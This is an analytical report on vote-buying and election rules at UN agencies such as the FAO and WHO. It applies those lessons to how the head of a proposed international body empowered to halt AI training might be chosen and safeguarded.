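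Max-Otto Baumann, a German researcher on the UN, made a more balanced assessment in Welthungerhilfe's *The United Nations and China's Rise*, written after the 2023 election. He found that Chinese nationals held a disproportionate number of leadership posts in Qu's priority areas, and that diplomats thought Qu probably coordinated closely with the Chinese embassy. He was less sure how far this went beyond bad practice elsewhere in the UN.

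European governments were more concerned about oversight of the FAO's growing data work. In 2021 an EU delegate asked why one of its data projects was monitoring "social unrest". The FAO refused to put an intergovernmental body in charge of the platform and said all the data followed UN rules. This work was much smaller under earlier heads, so there is no close precedent.

Qu also postponed an inspection that might have settled some of these arguments. He had agreed to a review by the UN's Joint Inspection Unit in early 2020. The pandemic delayed it, and he then asked the inspectors to wait until 2024, after the next election. They had already begun work, so they suspended the review and reported him to the General Assembly. Baumann called the refusal unprecedented. The FAO replied that the review could no longer serve its original purpose of providing an independent view at the start of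 Qu's term. The previous review was about 20 years old, so earlier heads had also gone a long time without one, but this postponement was Qu's decision.

### Pesticides and Syngenta

In 2020 Qu signed a letter of intent with CropLife International, the main lobby group for pesticide makers. According to the US government-funded broadcaster VOA, the FAO also began a partnership with Syngenta, a seed and pesticide company owned by the Chinese state firm ChemChina. Baumann considered such agreements a clear change of course from Qu's predecessor, José Graziano da Silva, who had promoted farming methods based on ecological principles.

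The German journalists saw internal documents showing that the FAO had approved dozens of shipments of problematic pesticides to Asia and Africa since 2020. Many contained ingredients that the EU had banned as too toxic. Some were insecticides for emergencies such as locust plagues, but others were weedkillers and fungicides. Hans Dreyer, a former FAO employee, was shocked at how often the agency had approved such shipments.

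The FAO replied that it did not supply "highly hazardous" pesticides and sent only products that the recipient country had approved. This can be true even if the EU has banned the same products, because many poor countries have looser rules. The agency did not answer questions about specific shipments.

It is less certain that the shipments themselves were new. The journalists counted approvals since 2020, but neither DW nor VOA gives a count for earlier years. VOA cites a report by Mongabay, an environmental news site, that 95.8% of the pesticides the FAO delivered to East Africa between 2019 and 2021 could seriously harm people, fish or mammals. That category is broad, and the region had a severe locust plague in those years.

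According to the journalists' analysis of FAO data, Syngenta was by far the largest supplier. This is suspicious, since the Chinese state profits from Syngenta's sales and a Chinese director oversees crop protection. But Syngenta is one of the world's biggest pesticide companies and might have sold the most anyway. Its share of the FAO's purchases before 2019, and the competing bids, would show whether it received special treatment. CropLife's members also include Bayer of Germany and Sumitomo Chemical of Japan, so companies from other countries also stood to gain from closer relations.

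The German government told parliament that it had no information of its own about the shipments, and it rejected the suggestion that its contributions to the FAO strengthened China (Bundesregierung, *Deutsche Pflichtbeiträge an die Ernährungs- und Landwirtschaftsorganisation der Vereinten Nationen*, 2023). This answer does little to clear the agency, because the government also claimed to know nothing about ChemChina's stake in Syngenta, which was public knowledge.

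Allan Hruska, a former FAO crop specialist, said that the agency had lost its standing as an honest broker by partnering with CropLife. This is a fair criticism of Qu's policy, but so far nobody has identified an FAO safety finding that changed because of it.

### Hand-in-Hand and the Belt and Road

Qu's main programme, the Hand-in-Hand Initiative, uses maps and economic data to find poor regions where farming could grow, and brings governments together with investors. Baumann called its data platform impressive. Critics regard the programme as support for the Belt and Road Initiative. Baumann thought some projects, such as those in Panama, Laos and São Tomé and Príncipe, could be linked rather directly to China's interests, but the FAO did not publish enough for him to tell whether China benefited more than other members.

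The FAO had also endorsed the Belt and Road before Qu took office, as Clarke reported in July 2019. An American deputy director-general ran the unit responsible for Hand-in-Hand, and the US shared Qu's enthusiasm for technology, data and private investment. The US raised its voluntary contributions to the FAO from $158 million in 2020 to $449 million in 2022, which it is unlikely to have done if it considered the agency a tool of Chinese foreign policy.

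Even Qu's critics respected parts of his management reform, according to Baumann. He simplified the senior structure, which many people thought overdue, though this also strengthened his position. He worked to make the staff more professional and gave the FAO a larger role at climate conferences and G20 meetings. Members approved the first increase in its core budget in 12 years, but this did little more than cover inflation. Civil society groups complained that he neglected the right to food and weakened the committee in which they have a voice. In a speech to the Council in late 2026, Qu said the FAO's "renaissance" had become "a concrete and visible reality" (FAO).

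### The 2023 re-election

Qu won a second term on 2 July 2023 with 168 of 182 votes. Iraq and Tajikistan had nominated candidates against him, but both candidates withdrew, Iraq's on 6 March and Tajikistan's on 3 April. Runde speculated that the US had helped bring about the withdrawals so that Qu would accept Cindy McCain, an American, as head of the World Food Programme. The FAO's Director-General has a say in that appointment, which McCain received on 2 March. Runde offered no evidence beyond the dates and did not explain how the US would have persuaded Iraq and Tajikistan to withdraw their candidates.

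No Western government nominated a rival. Baumann thought Western governments were coming to accept China's role because they wanted to keep China in the UN and avoid too much conflict there. Incumbents at UN agencies also usually win easily, as Runde acknowledged.

China's foreign ministry cited the large majority as proof that the world recognised Qu's work. Qu was the only candidate, so the result is weak evidence of that. But the ballot was secret, so members who objected to his record could have withheld their votes at little risk, and at most 14 of the 182 did so.

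## Do the rules against inducements work?

In 2009, ten years before Qu's first election, the UN's Joint Inspection Unit advised agencies' governing bodies to "condemn and prohibit" the kind of bargain that China's critics later alleged (Recommendation 7). The unit's report, by Zahran and colleagues, listed the favours that candidates and their governments had allegedly offered delegates in return for votes. Besides gifts and tours, these included donations, jobs and supply contracts for particular countries, and extra contributions to an agency's budget. The inspectors did not name the agencies or governments involved.

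They also wanted investigations, but only of people an agency could discipline, meaning candidates who already worked there and outsiders who won. Outsiders who lost would not be investigated, and neither would governments, although only governments can cancel a country's debts or close a market to its exports.

The agencies replied in a joint note (United Nations, 2010). They supported the principles of Recommendation 7, "subject to specific modalities of its implementation", and pointed out that most of the report's proposals were for member states to decide. They thought an outside authority should investigate an agency's head, because an internal office would have a conflict of interest. Some doubted that hearings with candidates would much affect a mainly political process.

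WHO's members acted on the recommendation in 2012 by asking for a code of conduct in line with it, and they adopted one in 2013. But the *Code of Conduct for the Election of the Director-General* does not prohibit anything; it describes itself as a "political understanding" that recommends desirable behaviour and is not legally binding.

### The WHO and FAO codes compared

The FAO began work on a code after the 2019 election, when its Council asked for a review of voting procedures. The Council's independent chairperson held thirteen informal consultations between February 2020 and February 2023, according to FAO's *Introduction to Item 21* (2023). Members agreed on a text by consensus on 9 February 2023, and the Council recommended it to the Conference that met in July, so adoption should have been a formality.

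The table compares the WHO code, as amended in 2020, with FAO's *Draft Voluntary Code of Conduct for Voting procedures under Rule XII* (2023), the text that went to the Conference.

| Subject | WHO code | FAO code |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The whole campaign and the vote | The vote and the count |
| Benefits in return for support | States and candidates should not give, accept or promise them | No clause |
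| Aid to other members | Nominating states should disclose it | No clause |
| Campaign spending | States and candidates should disclose amounts and sources | No clause |
| Candidates' travel | Should be limited | No clause |
| Announcing a vote in advance | States should refrain | No clause |
| Phones | States should not use them to broadcast private meetings | Voters "should best" leave them outside the voting area |
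| Booths and counting | Left to the rules of procedure | Detailed instructions |
| Penalty for a state that breaks the code | None | None |

The WHO's clause on benefits applies to governments that accept benefits as well as those that offer them. It covers "financial or other benefits" given as a quid pro quo "for the support of a candidate". Read strictly, those words exclude threats and may also exclude withdrawals. Moungui endorsed nobody when he withdrew from the FAO race, so Cameroon could have said it had not supported a candidate. However, the clause gives such benefits only as an example of improperly influencing the election, so a critic could still argue that a paid withdrawal breaks the code.

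Another clause asks states and candidates to avoid promises to any person or organization that could undermine, or appear to undermine, the integrity of the election. Geslain-Lanéelle's offer to give the US a deputy's post might well have broken it.

The code also asks governments not to announce how they will vote. This could make public endorsements harder to buy, but a government can still praise a candidate without mentioning its vote.

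The FAO code does not mention inducements. It concentrates on keeping the ballot secret, which makes votes harder to buy. Delegates should not show anyone a completed ballot paper, and tellers should not try to find out how anyone voted. The booths must be visible to the other delegates but far enough away that nobody outside the voting area can see a vote. If the number of envelopes in the box differs from the number of voters, the vote is invalid and the members vote again.

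The FAO code's wording on phones is weak. The official in charge of the election may use any appropriate means to keep recording devices out of the room where the count takes place, but the code only advises voters to leave theirs outside. It also lists sovereignty among its principles, which the WHO code does not. Both may be concessions to China and the other states that claimed a sovereign right to photograph their ballots. When Qu stood for re-election in July 2023, the FAO went further than its code and required delegates to hand over their phones before voting.

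The WHO has relied on delegates to switch their devices off during the vote. According to WHO's *Evaluación de la elección de Director General* (2019), a review of the 2017 election, members proposed keeping this practice. The FAO's practice gives better protection, because a delegate who wanted to prove to a buyer how they had voted could switch a phone back on in the booth under the WHO's.

The European Union (2023) regretted that the FAO code did not cover all of the agency's elections. Members also elect the Council, for example, and a government that buys votes for a Council seat may use the same methods as in a race for Director-General. The code allows the Conference to review whether to extend it to other secret ballots.

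### What would the WHO's rule have revealed about Cameroon?

The aid clause is the part of the WHO code most relevant to the allegation about Cameroon. Under WHO's *Evaluation of the election of the Director-General of the World Health Organization* (2020), the decision that amended the code, a state that nominates a candidate should promptly disclose "grants or aid funding" to other members. The clause covers the campaign and the two years before it.

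WHO's consolidated version of the code leaves out the words about the campaign period, although it is supposed to include the 2020 amendments. This looks like a clerical error, since WHO's *Process for the election of the Director-General*, the handbook for the 2021–22 election, has the full wording. Still, a government that wanted to keep quiet about a payment made during the campaign could cite the shorter version.

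If the clause had applied to the FAO in 2019, China would have had to disclose its aid to other members, because it had nominated Qu. The January cancellation fell within the campaign period, since nominations had already opened. It is less clear whether the cancellation would have counted as aid, because the code does not define the term. Cancelling a debt benefits the debtor in much the same way as a grant to repay it, but China could have objected that it had not paid Cameroon anything.

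| Event | Would China have had to disclose it? |
|---|---|
| Cancellation of interest-free loans, January 2019 | Probably, if debt relief counts as aid |
| Agreement in principle to reschedule the Eximbank loans, April 2019 | Probably not, because Cameroon still had to repay them |
| Final rescheduling agreement, July 2019 | No, because the election was over |
| Any request to withdraw Moungui | No |
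| Any threat to delay or refuse debt relief | No |

The entry for Cameroon would have added little, because the press had reported the cancellation within five days, though it might have settled whether the amount was $78.4 million or about $37 million. The entries for other countries would have been more useful, because they would have shown whether Cameroon received unusually generous relief and whether China had been generous to other governments whose votes it needed.

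The disclosure period also ends too early. A buyer that promises to pay only if its candidate wins will pay after the campaign. Asking the winner's government to disclose its aid for another two years would help reveal these payments.

The aid clause also applies only to governments that nominate a candidate. The US had no candidate in the 2020 WIPO election, so a similar clause there would not have required it to disclose anything, even though China accused it of threatening countries' aid. The WHO also doesn't ask governments that receive aid to report it. If both donors and recipients had to report aid, one side's report might include payments missing from the other's.

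### What have governments disclosed?

The race that ended in 2017 was the WHO's first under the code, which *Public health round-up* (2016) described as new when nominations opened. According to BusinessDay, the British government disclosed spending about €72,000 up to March 2017 on the campaign of its candidate, David Nabarro. Nabarro had been to more than 40 countries. If that sum paid for all the visits, they cost about €1,800 each, which might cover flights and hotels but not much of the time British diplomats spent on the campaign.

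A week before the vote, Mukesh Kapila, a professor of global health at the University of Manchester, accused Nabarro of using UN and WHO staff in his campaign, contrary to the code (UN Tribune, 2017). Nabarro tweeted that he had been transparent about his campaign finances, which did not address the accusation about staff. Under the code, no one was responsible for deciding whether Kapila was right.

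When members reviewed the election in 2019, they acknowledged that the code had no procedure for investigating alleged breaches. They thought this was partly because they had chosen not to make it binding. Several changes were under discussion:

- Members broadly supported firmer wording on disclosure. The original code had asked governments only to try to disclose their spending and aid.
- They were interested in an independent outside panel to monitor compliance.
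- They could not agree to limit candidates' travel, because countries far from Geneva might then have fewer chances to meet them.

The Executive Board asked WHO staff to find out whether other UN agencies had binding or enforceable codes, according to WHO's *Évaluation de l’élection du Directeur général de l’Organisation mondiale de la Santé* (2020). In November 2020 the World Health Assembly adopted firmer wording on disclosure, but its amendments did not create a panel.

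Compliance in the present race has been poor so far. By 26 November 2026, two months before the Board's shortlisting vote, only Belgium and Spain had filed spending reports with the WHO, according to *Four Of Seven WHO Director-General Contenders Have Yet To Disclose Campaign Financing* (Sassmannshausen, 2026). Belgium reported spending about $29,900 on travel and events to promote Hans Kluge between August and 11 November. The money came from public health funds and personal contributions, and the Belgian foreign ministry helped with logistics. Spain reported €14,510 for María Neira's campaign.

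Botswana's nominee, Gevorg Tamamyan, gave his budget to a news site but had not filed it with the WHO. The nominees of China, Indonesia, Qatar and Saudi Arabia had released no figures, although two of them promised to file later.

These governments may still file disclosures before the Board votes in January or the Assembly votes in May. The code calls for prompt disclosure but sets no deadline, which makes it hard to tell when a government has broken the rule. The code also calls on every nominating government to pledge that it and its candidate will comply. The WHO publishes these pledges, so a government that never files will at least have broken a public promise.

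The WHO's rules allow some campaigns to stay hidden for weeks. A government can ask the WHO to name its candidate early or keep the nomination confidential until the official announcement, as Sassmannshausen (2026) explained in *As WHO Nominations For Next Director-General Close, Six Contenders Emerge*. Six names were public when nominations closed on 24 September. In late October, the WHO (2026) announced seven candidates, including China's Li Song, who was not among the six. The delay gives the WHO time to translate the nominations and send them to all members together. But a government that keeps its candidate secret cannot disclose what it is spending on the campaign.

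Even full compliance with the spending rule would reveal little about inducements. A $30,000 travel budget matters little compared with a cancelled loan, and the filings by Belgium and Spain cover campaign costs rather than aid. Both countries already report their aid to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, so the aid clause would reveal less new information about them than about China.

Spain is also campaigning for Luis Planas in the FAO election due in mid-2027. The FAO code does not call for Spain to disclose its spending on him or its aid to the governments whose votes he needs. The same is true of Ireland and Italy, which have the other two European candidates.

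According to PassBlue's *UN Secretary-General Race* (2026), a group of 27 states reminded the General Assembly in March that candidates for Secretary-General are supposed to disclose their sources of funding. One proposal was to publish the disclosures on a UN web page beside each candidate's CV, which would make it obvious who had not filed. But like the WHO's spending rule, this would address campaign costs, not favours to voters.

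### Which rules have consequences?

Agencies have been more successful at controlling candidates who work for them. In July 2026, the WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, issued guidelines that require regional directors to go on leave at half pay if they run for his post. They had been exempt because member states elect them. Health Policy Watch reported that regional leaders' frequent trips to donor capitals had already drawn scrutiny. Hanan Balkhy, the Saudi candidate, went on leave on 4 August. Kluge followed on 21 August, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO’s European Regional Office Head Hans Kluge Enters Race for Director-General* (2026).

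Some other organizations have similar or stricter rules:

| Organization | Rule |
|---|---|
| International Telecommunication Union | Staff who run for elected posts go on unpaid leave the day after they submit their candidacy |
| Pan American Health Organization | Internal candidates for its top post must resign or take leave once members receive the list of nominees |
| ILO | Candidates may not use the organization's resources for their campaigns |

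Zahran and colleagues described the first of these rules in 2009, and a paper for a WHO working group on the election described the other two. Such rules can still fail if candidates delay announcing their candidacy. The inspectors heard that some internal candidates waited until about a month before the deadline to announce, and used their staff and offices to campaign in the meantime.

A UN agency can put a regional director on leave or start disciplinary proceedings, but it has no comparable power over the Chinese or American government. Leave rules therefore help against the misuse of an agency's own money and staff, as in the WHO contracts of 1992–93, but not against debt relief from a government. Even against misuse of agency resources, the rules have a large gap, because an agency's head usually stays in office while running for re-election.

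The World Health Assembly has approved a procedure for investigating misconduct by the WHO's head, after six years of discussion. The WHO's internal oversight office has to recommend that an investigation begin, and Health Policy Watch's *WHA Approves First-Ever Procedure for Investigating a WHO Director General* points out that this office is under the Director-General's authority. The office also reports to the Executive Board every year, which gives it some independence, but the arrangement is close to the conflict of interest that agencies warned about in 2010. The FAO was still comparing other agencies' procedures in October 2025, according to its *Recommendation 7 of the JIU Report* (2025), which concerns a recommendation the Joint Inspection Unit made in 2020.

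No state or candidate appears to have been penalized under either code. In the 1993 WHO case, which predates both codes, Komba-Kono of Sierra Leone lost his government job for voting against his instructions, not for accepting a WHO contract.

Members could attach conditions to nominations without claiming the power to punish governments. The WHO already does this for less important matters. Under its handbook for the 2021–22 election, a candidate's CV could not exceed 3,500 words, and the Board's chair would shorten any that did. Candidates also had to undergo a medical examination. The WHO could require a list of aid and debt relief with each nomination, and refuse to circulate nominations without one. But members would have to approve the change, and the governments with the most to disclose would probably oppose it.

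### Do term limits help?

Term limits address one source of inducements, a sitting head's power to reward supporters with contracts and jobs. The FAO and the ILO both adopted a two-term limit in 2009, after each had reappointed a head for a third term. Zahran and colleagues recommended that every agency do the same and limit each term to five years, to rotate posts between regions and bring in new ideas. A limit also restricts how often a head can use the office to campaign. Qu is in his second term, so he cannot run in 2027.

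Some governments told the inspectors that they would prefer a single term. A head would then never campaign for re-election while running the agency. But more elections would have no incumbent, and these are often the most competitive. With four-year terms, the FAO would hold such an election every four years, instead of every eight if each head served two terms. Governments would have more occasions to offer each other inducements, so a single term would suit an agency more concerned about misuse of its own budget than about foreign debt relief.

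A head who cannot run again may also feel freer to resist the governments that supported the first campaign, but that freedom can make the head less responsive to the other members.

### Can disclosure deter inducements without enforcement?

The evidence from the WHO gives sceptics a strong case. The system depends on what governments choose to report, and nobody independently audits the figures, as Sassmannshausen (2026) noted in *WHO Sets Out Timetable and Ethical Guardrails for Election of New Director-General*. Terms such as "limited" travel are vague enough for governments to interpret as they like. A voluntary code is also unlikely to make a government disclose that it paid for a candidate's withdrawal.

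Others think openness would do more. A contributor to Graduate Institute's *GHC news WHO DG election 2016* (2019) argued that the WHO need not limit campaign spending but should demand full disclosure of it, including spending on staff, consultants and entertainment. The contributor also wanted to end secret voting in the Assembly, arguing that ministers vote as representatives of their people. WHO members rejected that idea in their 2019 review, partly because open votes could damage their relations with whoever won.

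Disclosure can deter a bargain by making it riskier. Suppose a government would accept $1 million to withdraw its candidate if nobody could find out, but expects a scandal to cost it $5 million. With a 10% chance of exposure, it would want at least $1.5 million. If mandatory, audited reporting by both donors and recipients raised that chance to 40%, it would want at least $3 million. Voluntary reporting, which the buyer could ignore, might hardly change the price.

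A large creditor could afford either sum, so the higher price alone would not stop it. Disclosure would deter such a creditor mainly if it also feared the scandal, for example because other members might turn against its candidate. For that to happen, the information would have to come out before the vote, and members would have to care about it and be able to tell a suspicious payment from ordinary aid.

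Publishing aid could even help a generous donor's campaign, since the list would remind poor governments who had paid for their hospitals and roads. This is a reason to publish the dates and terms of each benefit as well as the amount. A loan cancelled under a programme that began years earlier looks less suspicious than one cancelled a week before a rival withdraws.

The WHO code has had modest benefits. It gave Kapila a written standard to cite in 2017, and it allowed journalists in 2026 to ask seven campaigns about their money and report which ones had not answered. No one has shown that it has prevented an inducement, but prevention would be hard to detect because an offer that a government decides not to make leaves no record.

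For votes in a secret ballot, collecting phones at the door is probably more useful than either code's appeal to good conduct, because it stops a buyer from getting photographic proof of a vote even if the buyer intends to break the rules. It doesn't help with a candidate's withdrawal, like Moungui's, which a buyer can see without a photograph. In such a case, members would need to know what the two governments had exchanged, and neither the FAO's rules nor the WHO's require the governments to disclose it.

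## Who would choose the head of a body that can halt AI training?

Governments have not yet created a trigger body, an international body with authority to halt or limit training by declaring that an AI system has crossed a capability threshold. The closest existing body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which publishes assessments of the technology but cannot stop anyone from training a model.

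### The UN's panel on AI

The General Assembly established the panel in August 2025, according to the United Nations Information Center. More than 2,600 people applied after an open call, according to CADE's *UN chief submits list of experts for new global AI scientific panel*. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies reviewed the candidates, according to Citizen Portal's *UN announces independent international scientific panel on AI approved by General Assembly*, an automated summary of a UN briefing. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 names on 4 February 2026.

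The Assembly appointed all 40 eight days later for three-year terms, by 117 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the US requested the vote and that the US and Paraguay voted against the list. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. She objected to the panel rather than to any expert, and IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* reports that the list included two nominations from the US. Ukraine abstained and expressed serious reservations about Russia's nominee, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject that expert alone.

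A government that wanted a friendly expert on the panel would therefore have gained little by courting the Assembly and more by influencing Guterres or the three reviewing agencies.

The vote did not decide who would lead the panel. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) names the co-chairs as Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. It is unclear from public accounts who chose them.

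Governments had already argued over their own role in the UN's AI panel. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations and written by a former negotiator for 134 developing countries, reports that those countries wanted more say in nominating experts and some influence over how the panel worked, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides settled on a vague resolution with no process for setting the panel's rules of procedure.

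Both sides wanted to keep technology companies from influencing the panel, yet four of its 40 members work mainly for large American ones. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, also alleged close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties suggest that companies, as well as governments, might try to influence a body that can halt AI training, though they do not show that anyone changed a finding.

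The members' terms end in February 2029. If the UN keeps the same procedure, Guterres's successor will propose the next list. A promise that a candidate made to a permanent member of the Security Council could therefore affect who assesses AI, even if nobody offered the experts anything. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that the choice of successor is critical for AI governance. One candidate has called for regulating AI much like nuclear weapons (AFP, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026).

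### What do the treaty proposals say?

Three published proposals would give an international body or network the power to pause AI training. Most of their thresholds are based on computation rather than capability, because nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do. Computation is measured in FLOP, the arithmetic operations used in training.

| Proposal | Who would order a halt | Powers of the head | Who would choose the head |
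|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | A network of national AI safety institutes, with governments enforcing the pause | Not specified | Not specified |
| Draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It* website | A new agency | Can change thresholds for 30 days | A council of 15 governments, by two-thirds |
| US–China draft agreement | A new technical body | Can change thresholds for 30 days and release secret test results | The US and China, by consensus |

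*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposed the conditional treaty. The institutes would set a computing threshold and test models above it during training. If they found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to pause the model's development. The recommendations do not mention a head or explain how the institutes would resolve disagreements. A government could influence its own institute by appointing the director, without having to win an international election. China had no official institute when the proposal came out, though researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did similar work.

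*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is closer to existing UN practice. Each member would have one vote in a conference that elected ten of the council's 15 governments, and the permanent members of the Security Council would hold the other five seats. The head would serve a four-year term, renewable once.

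The US–China draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. These limits are low, since about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

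A fixed limit on training compute would leave the head little discretion to sell, because simple arithmetic would show whether a run had exceeded it. But better algorithms make a given amount of computing more dangerous over time, so someone has to keep revising the limit. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed start anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range, so a head could defend many different numbers. The technical body in the US–China draft could also use its judgement to pause a permitted run over "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors".

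Either government could veto the technical body's decisions, apparently including an order to pause one of its own companies' training runs, so it would not need to bribe the head to prevent a halt. But a veto cannot make a reluctant head act. Suppose China persuaded the head to ignore a dangerous run at a Chinese company. The US could complain, but the council would need China's consent to inspect the site or find a violation. Removing the head would also need China's consent.

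The US would then still have what the draft calls protective actions, including cyberattacks and military strikes. Scher and colleagues intend these only for when peaceful methods have failed. A head who had been corrupted by one side would take away one of those peaceful methods. A false accusation of corruption could also give a government a pretext for an attack.

Two other papers discuss who would start or end restrictions. In *The Closing Window* (2026), restrictions begin once major governments judge the risk of further development unacceptable, and states verify one another's compliance. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that a new organization set the conditions for relaxing limits after a fixed period. One option is to require an expert council's approval. Finke expects companies to try hard to satisfy the conditions whether or not AI has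 become safer, and other interested parties to try to keep the limits in place after the danger has passed. Inducements could therefore be offered to end a halt as well as to prevent one.

### Three ways to choose the head

If all members elected the head, as at the FAO, paying rivals to withdraw would again be easier than buying secret votes. But a head elected mainly by states without advanced AI companies might lack authority over the few states that have them. The US did not accept the UN's AI panel even though 117 countries voted for it.

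At the IAEA, a board of 35 governments appoints the Director General with the approval of the full membership. Anyone trying to buy votes would concentrate on the board, as Nakajima's supporters allegedly did at the WHO in 1993. Under the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, a candidate would need ten votes if all 15 council members voted, so six members could block a candidate. The five permanent members of the Security Council could do this with the support of one other government.

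A buyer could also start earlier by helping friendly governments win seats on the council. Half of the elected seats would be open each year. Disclosure rules that covered only the race for the head would miss favours given in council elections.

In the US–China draft, the council is too small to have undecided voters to buy. Each government could still demand something for its consent, such as lower tariffs or access to chips, but that would be a bargain between two powerful states, and either could refuse. If they couldn't agree on a head, the post might stay empty, since the draft names no acting head. A vacancy would suit whichever government wanted fewer emergency restrictions.

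An independent search panel would take the choice away from diplomats. Governments could not offer their votes for the post in exchange for votes in other elections, and the panel could require candidates to have technical knowledge. However, a buyer might influence individual panel members with a job or research grant, which would cost less than influencing a government with debt relief. A buyer could also try to control who appointed the panel. If governments had to approve the panel's choice, a buyer could offer them inducements at that stage.

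The earlier model of secret votes, again with a loss of $1 million and coin-tossing voters, gives a rough idea of how size matters.

| Who votes | Chance that one vote is decisive | Smallest payment per vote |
|---|---|---|
| 191 member states, simple majority | 6% | $17 million |
| Council of 15, two-thirds majority | 12% | $8 million |
| Search panel of seven, simple majority | 31% | $3.2 million |

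The last figure is probably too high. If a panellist expected to lose only $100,000 by choosing the worse candidate, the payment would fall to $320,000. But a panel of seven is easier to vet than 191 governments, and it could ban its members from accepting jobs or grants from interested parties for several years.

### How far does the comparison with the FAO hold?

The comparison holds best for a body where every state has one vote on who leads it. Most members would have no company able to train the most advanced models, so the head's decisions might seem remote to them, while a cancelled loan would help immediately. Many would be the same poor states whose votes matter at the FAO. It would also be easy to reward them legitimately. Scher and colleagues suggest offering countries access to AI infrastructure to attract them to their agreement, so a data centre promised in exchange for a vote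 could be hard to distinguish from a legitimate incentive to join.

Higher stakes could make votes harder or easier to buy. A government that believed a bad head might allow a catastrophe would demand far more for its vote than one choosing between agricultural experts, but a buyer would also offer more. Finke puts the American lead over China in AI at about seven months. A head who halted American training for 30 days while Chinese training continued would cut that lead by about a seventh. The United States could veto such an order under the US–China draft, but would have only one vote in 15 under the *If Anyone Builds It* draft.

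The comparison with the FAO is weaker if the trigger body depends on two countries. No single government can block a candidate at the FAO, but a trigger body could do little without the cooperation of both the US and China, whatever the other members thought. Either country could refuse to obey a head whose election it considered bought. A government that distrusts an FAO hunger estimate can also ignore it, but doing so causes little harm to anyone else.

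Secrecy would also make a trigger body's findings harder to check. Outsiders could examine the FAO's formula for hunger in China and identify the mistakes in its livestock report, but they would not be able to see the details of a test if those details showed how to make a model help with a cyberattack. The US–China draft keeps detailed test results secret unless the head thinks releasing them may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. It also requires the technical body to give both governments everything relevant to compliance, so they might be able to check the head's conclusions, but other members would have to trust a summary.

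Even honest testers might disagree about whether an AI system is safe. Scholefield and colleagues note that the British government's AI institute has said evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A head who wanted to help one country could therefore choose whichever of two reasonable interpretations favored that country, much as the World Bank's managers chose which Chinese data to change.

A body that can halt AI training would also have less time to act than the FAO, which publishes its main hunger estimate once a year and can correct it in the next edition. In the US–China draft, a government accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, and it must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council approving an inspection. Bourn's audit of the 1993 WHO election took more than two months, and Bustani waited 15 months for a ruling on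 his dismissal. An investigation that slow might establish that someone had bought the head's appointment, but only long after a dangerous training run had finished.

### Safeguards on the office

**A single term** would remove one source of pressure on the head. Both drafts that describe a head allow a second four-year term, and in the US–China version either government could refuse to renew it, so a head might avoid offending either of them near the end of the first term. But a single term would also mean replacing an experienced head more often and holding more open contests. A single term of seven years would reduce the number of contests, but members would have to live longer with a bad choice. A head who cannot run again may still want a good job afterwards, so the rule would need a ban on working for AI companies or accepting a government post for some years.

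**Disclosure of aid.** The WHO's clause on aid would be a starting point, but a body that can halt AI training would need reports from every government with a major AI developer, whether or not it had a candidate, and from the developers themselves. The reports would have to cover debt relief, investment, chips and cheap access to computing from two years before the head is chosen to two years after. They would be expensive to audit and might expose confidential commercial or security agreements. They would also include many innocent deals, because countries want data centres for reasons unrelated to the election. Disclosure would be most useful in a vote by all members and least useful between the US and China, which exchange concessions all the time.

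The head could have a deputy from a rival state. If the head came from a country friendly to the US, the deputy could come from one friendly to China, or the reverse. The deputy would see the same test results and could object if the head ignored them. How much this would help depends on whether the deputy could order a halt alone. Suppose each official, judging independently, would miss a real danger 20% of the time and order a needless halt 5% of the time.

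| Who can order a halt | Real dangers missed | Needless halts | Dangers missed if a bribed head ignores them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head alone | 20% | 5% | 100% |
| Either the head or the deputy | 4% | 10% | 20% |
| Only both together | 36% | 0.25% | 100% |

Letting either the head or the deputy order a halt protects well against a bribed head, but it roughly doubles the number of needless halts. The increase could be larger, because a deputy loyal to a rival might halt training just to slow a competitor. Keeping halts ordered by one person short would reduce this problem. Requiring both to agree would make bribery more useful, since bribing only one of them would be enough to prevent a halt.

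Candidates would also bargain with the deputy's post, as Geslain-Lanéelle did when she offered an American a deputy's post at the FAO. Reserving the post in advance for a particular group of countries would help. Even then, the head and deputy might spend much of their time reporting on each other to their own governments.

**Publication without the head's clearance.** Technical staff could have the right to publish their conclusions after a fixed period, perhaps 48 hours, even if the head objected. The head could dispute a finding but could not suppress it. Such a rule would have helped at the World Bank, where Kim's aides held back the 2018 report while they looked for ways to raise China's ranking.

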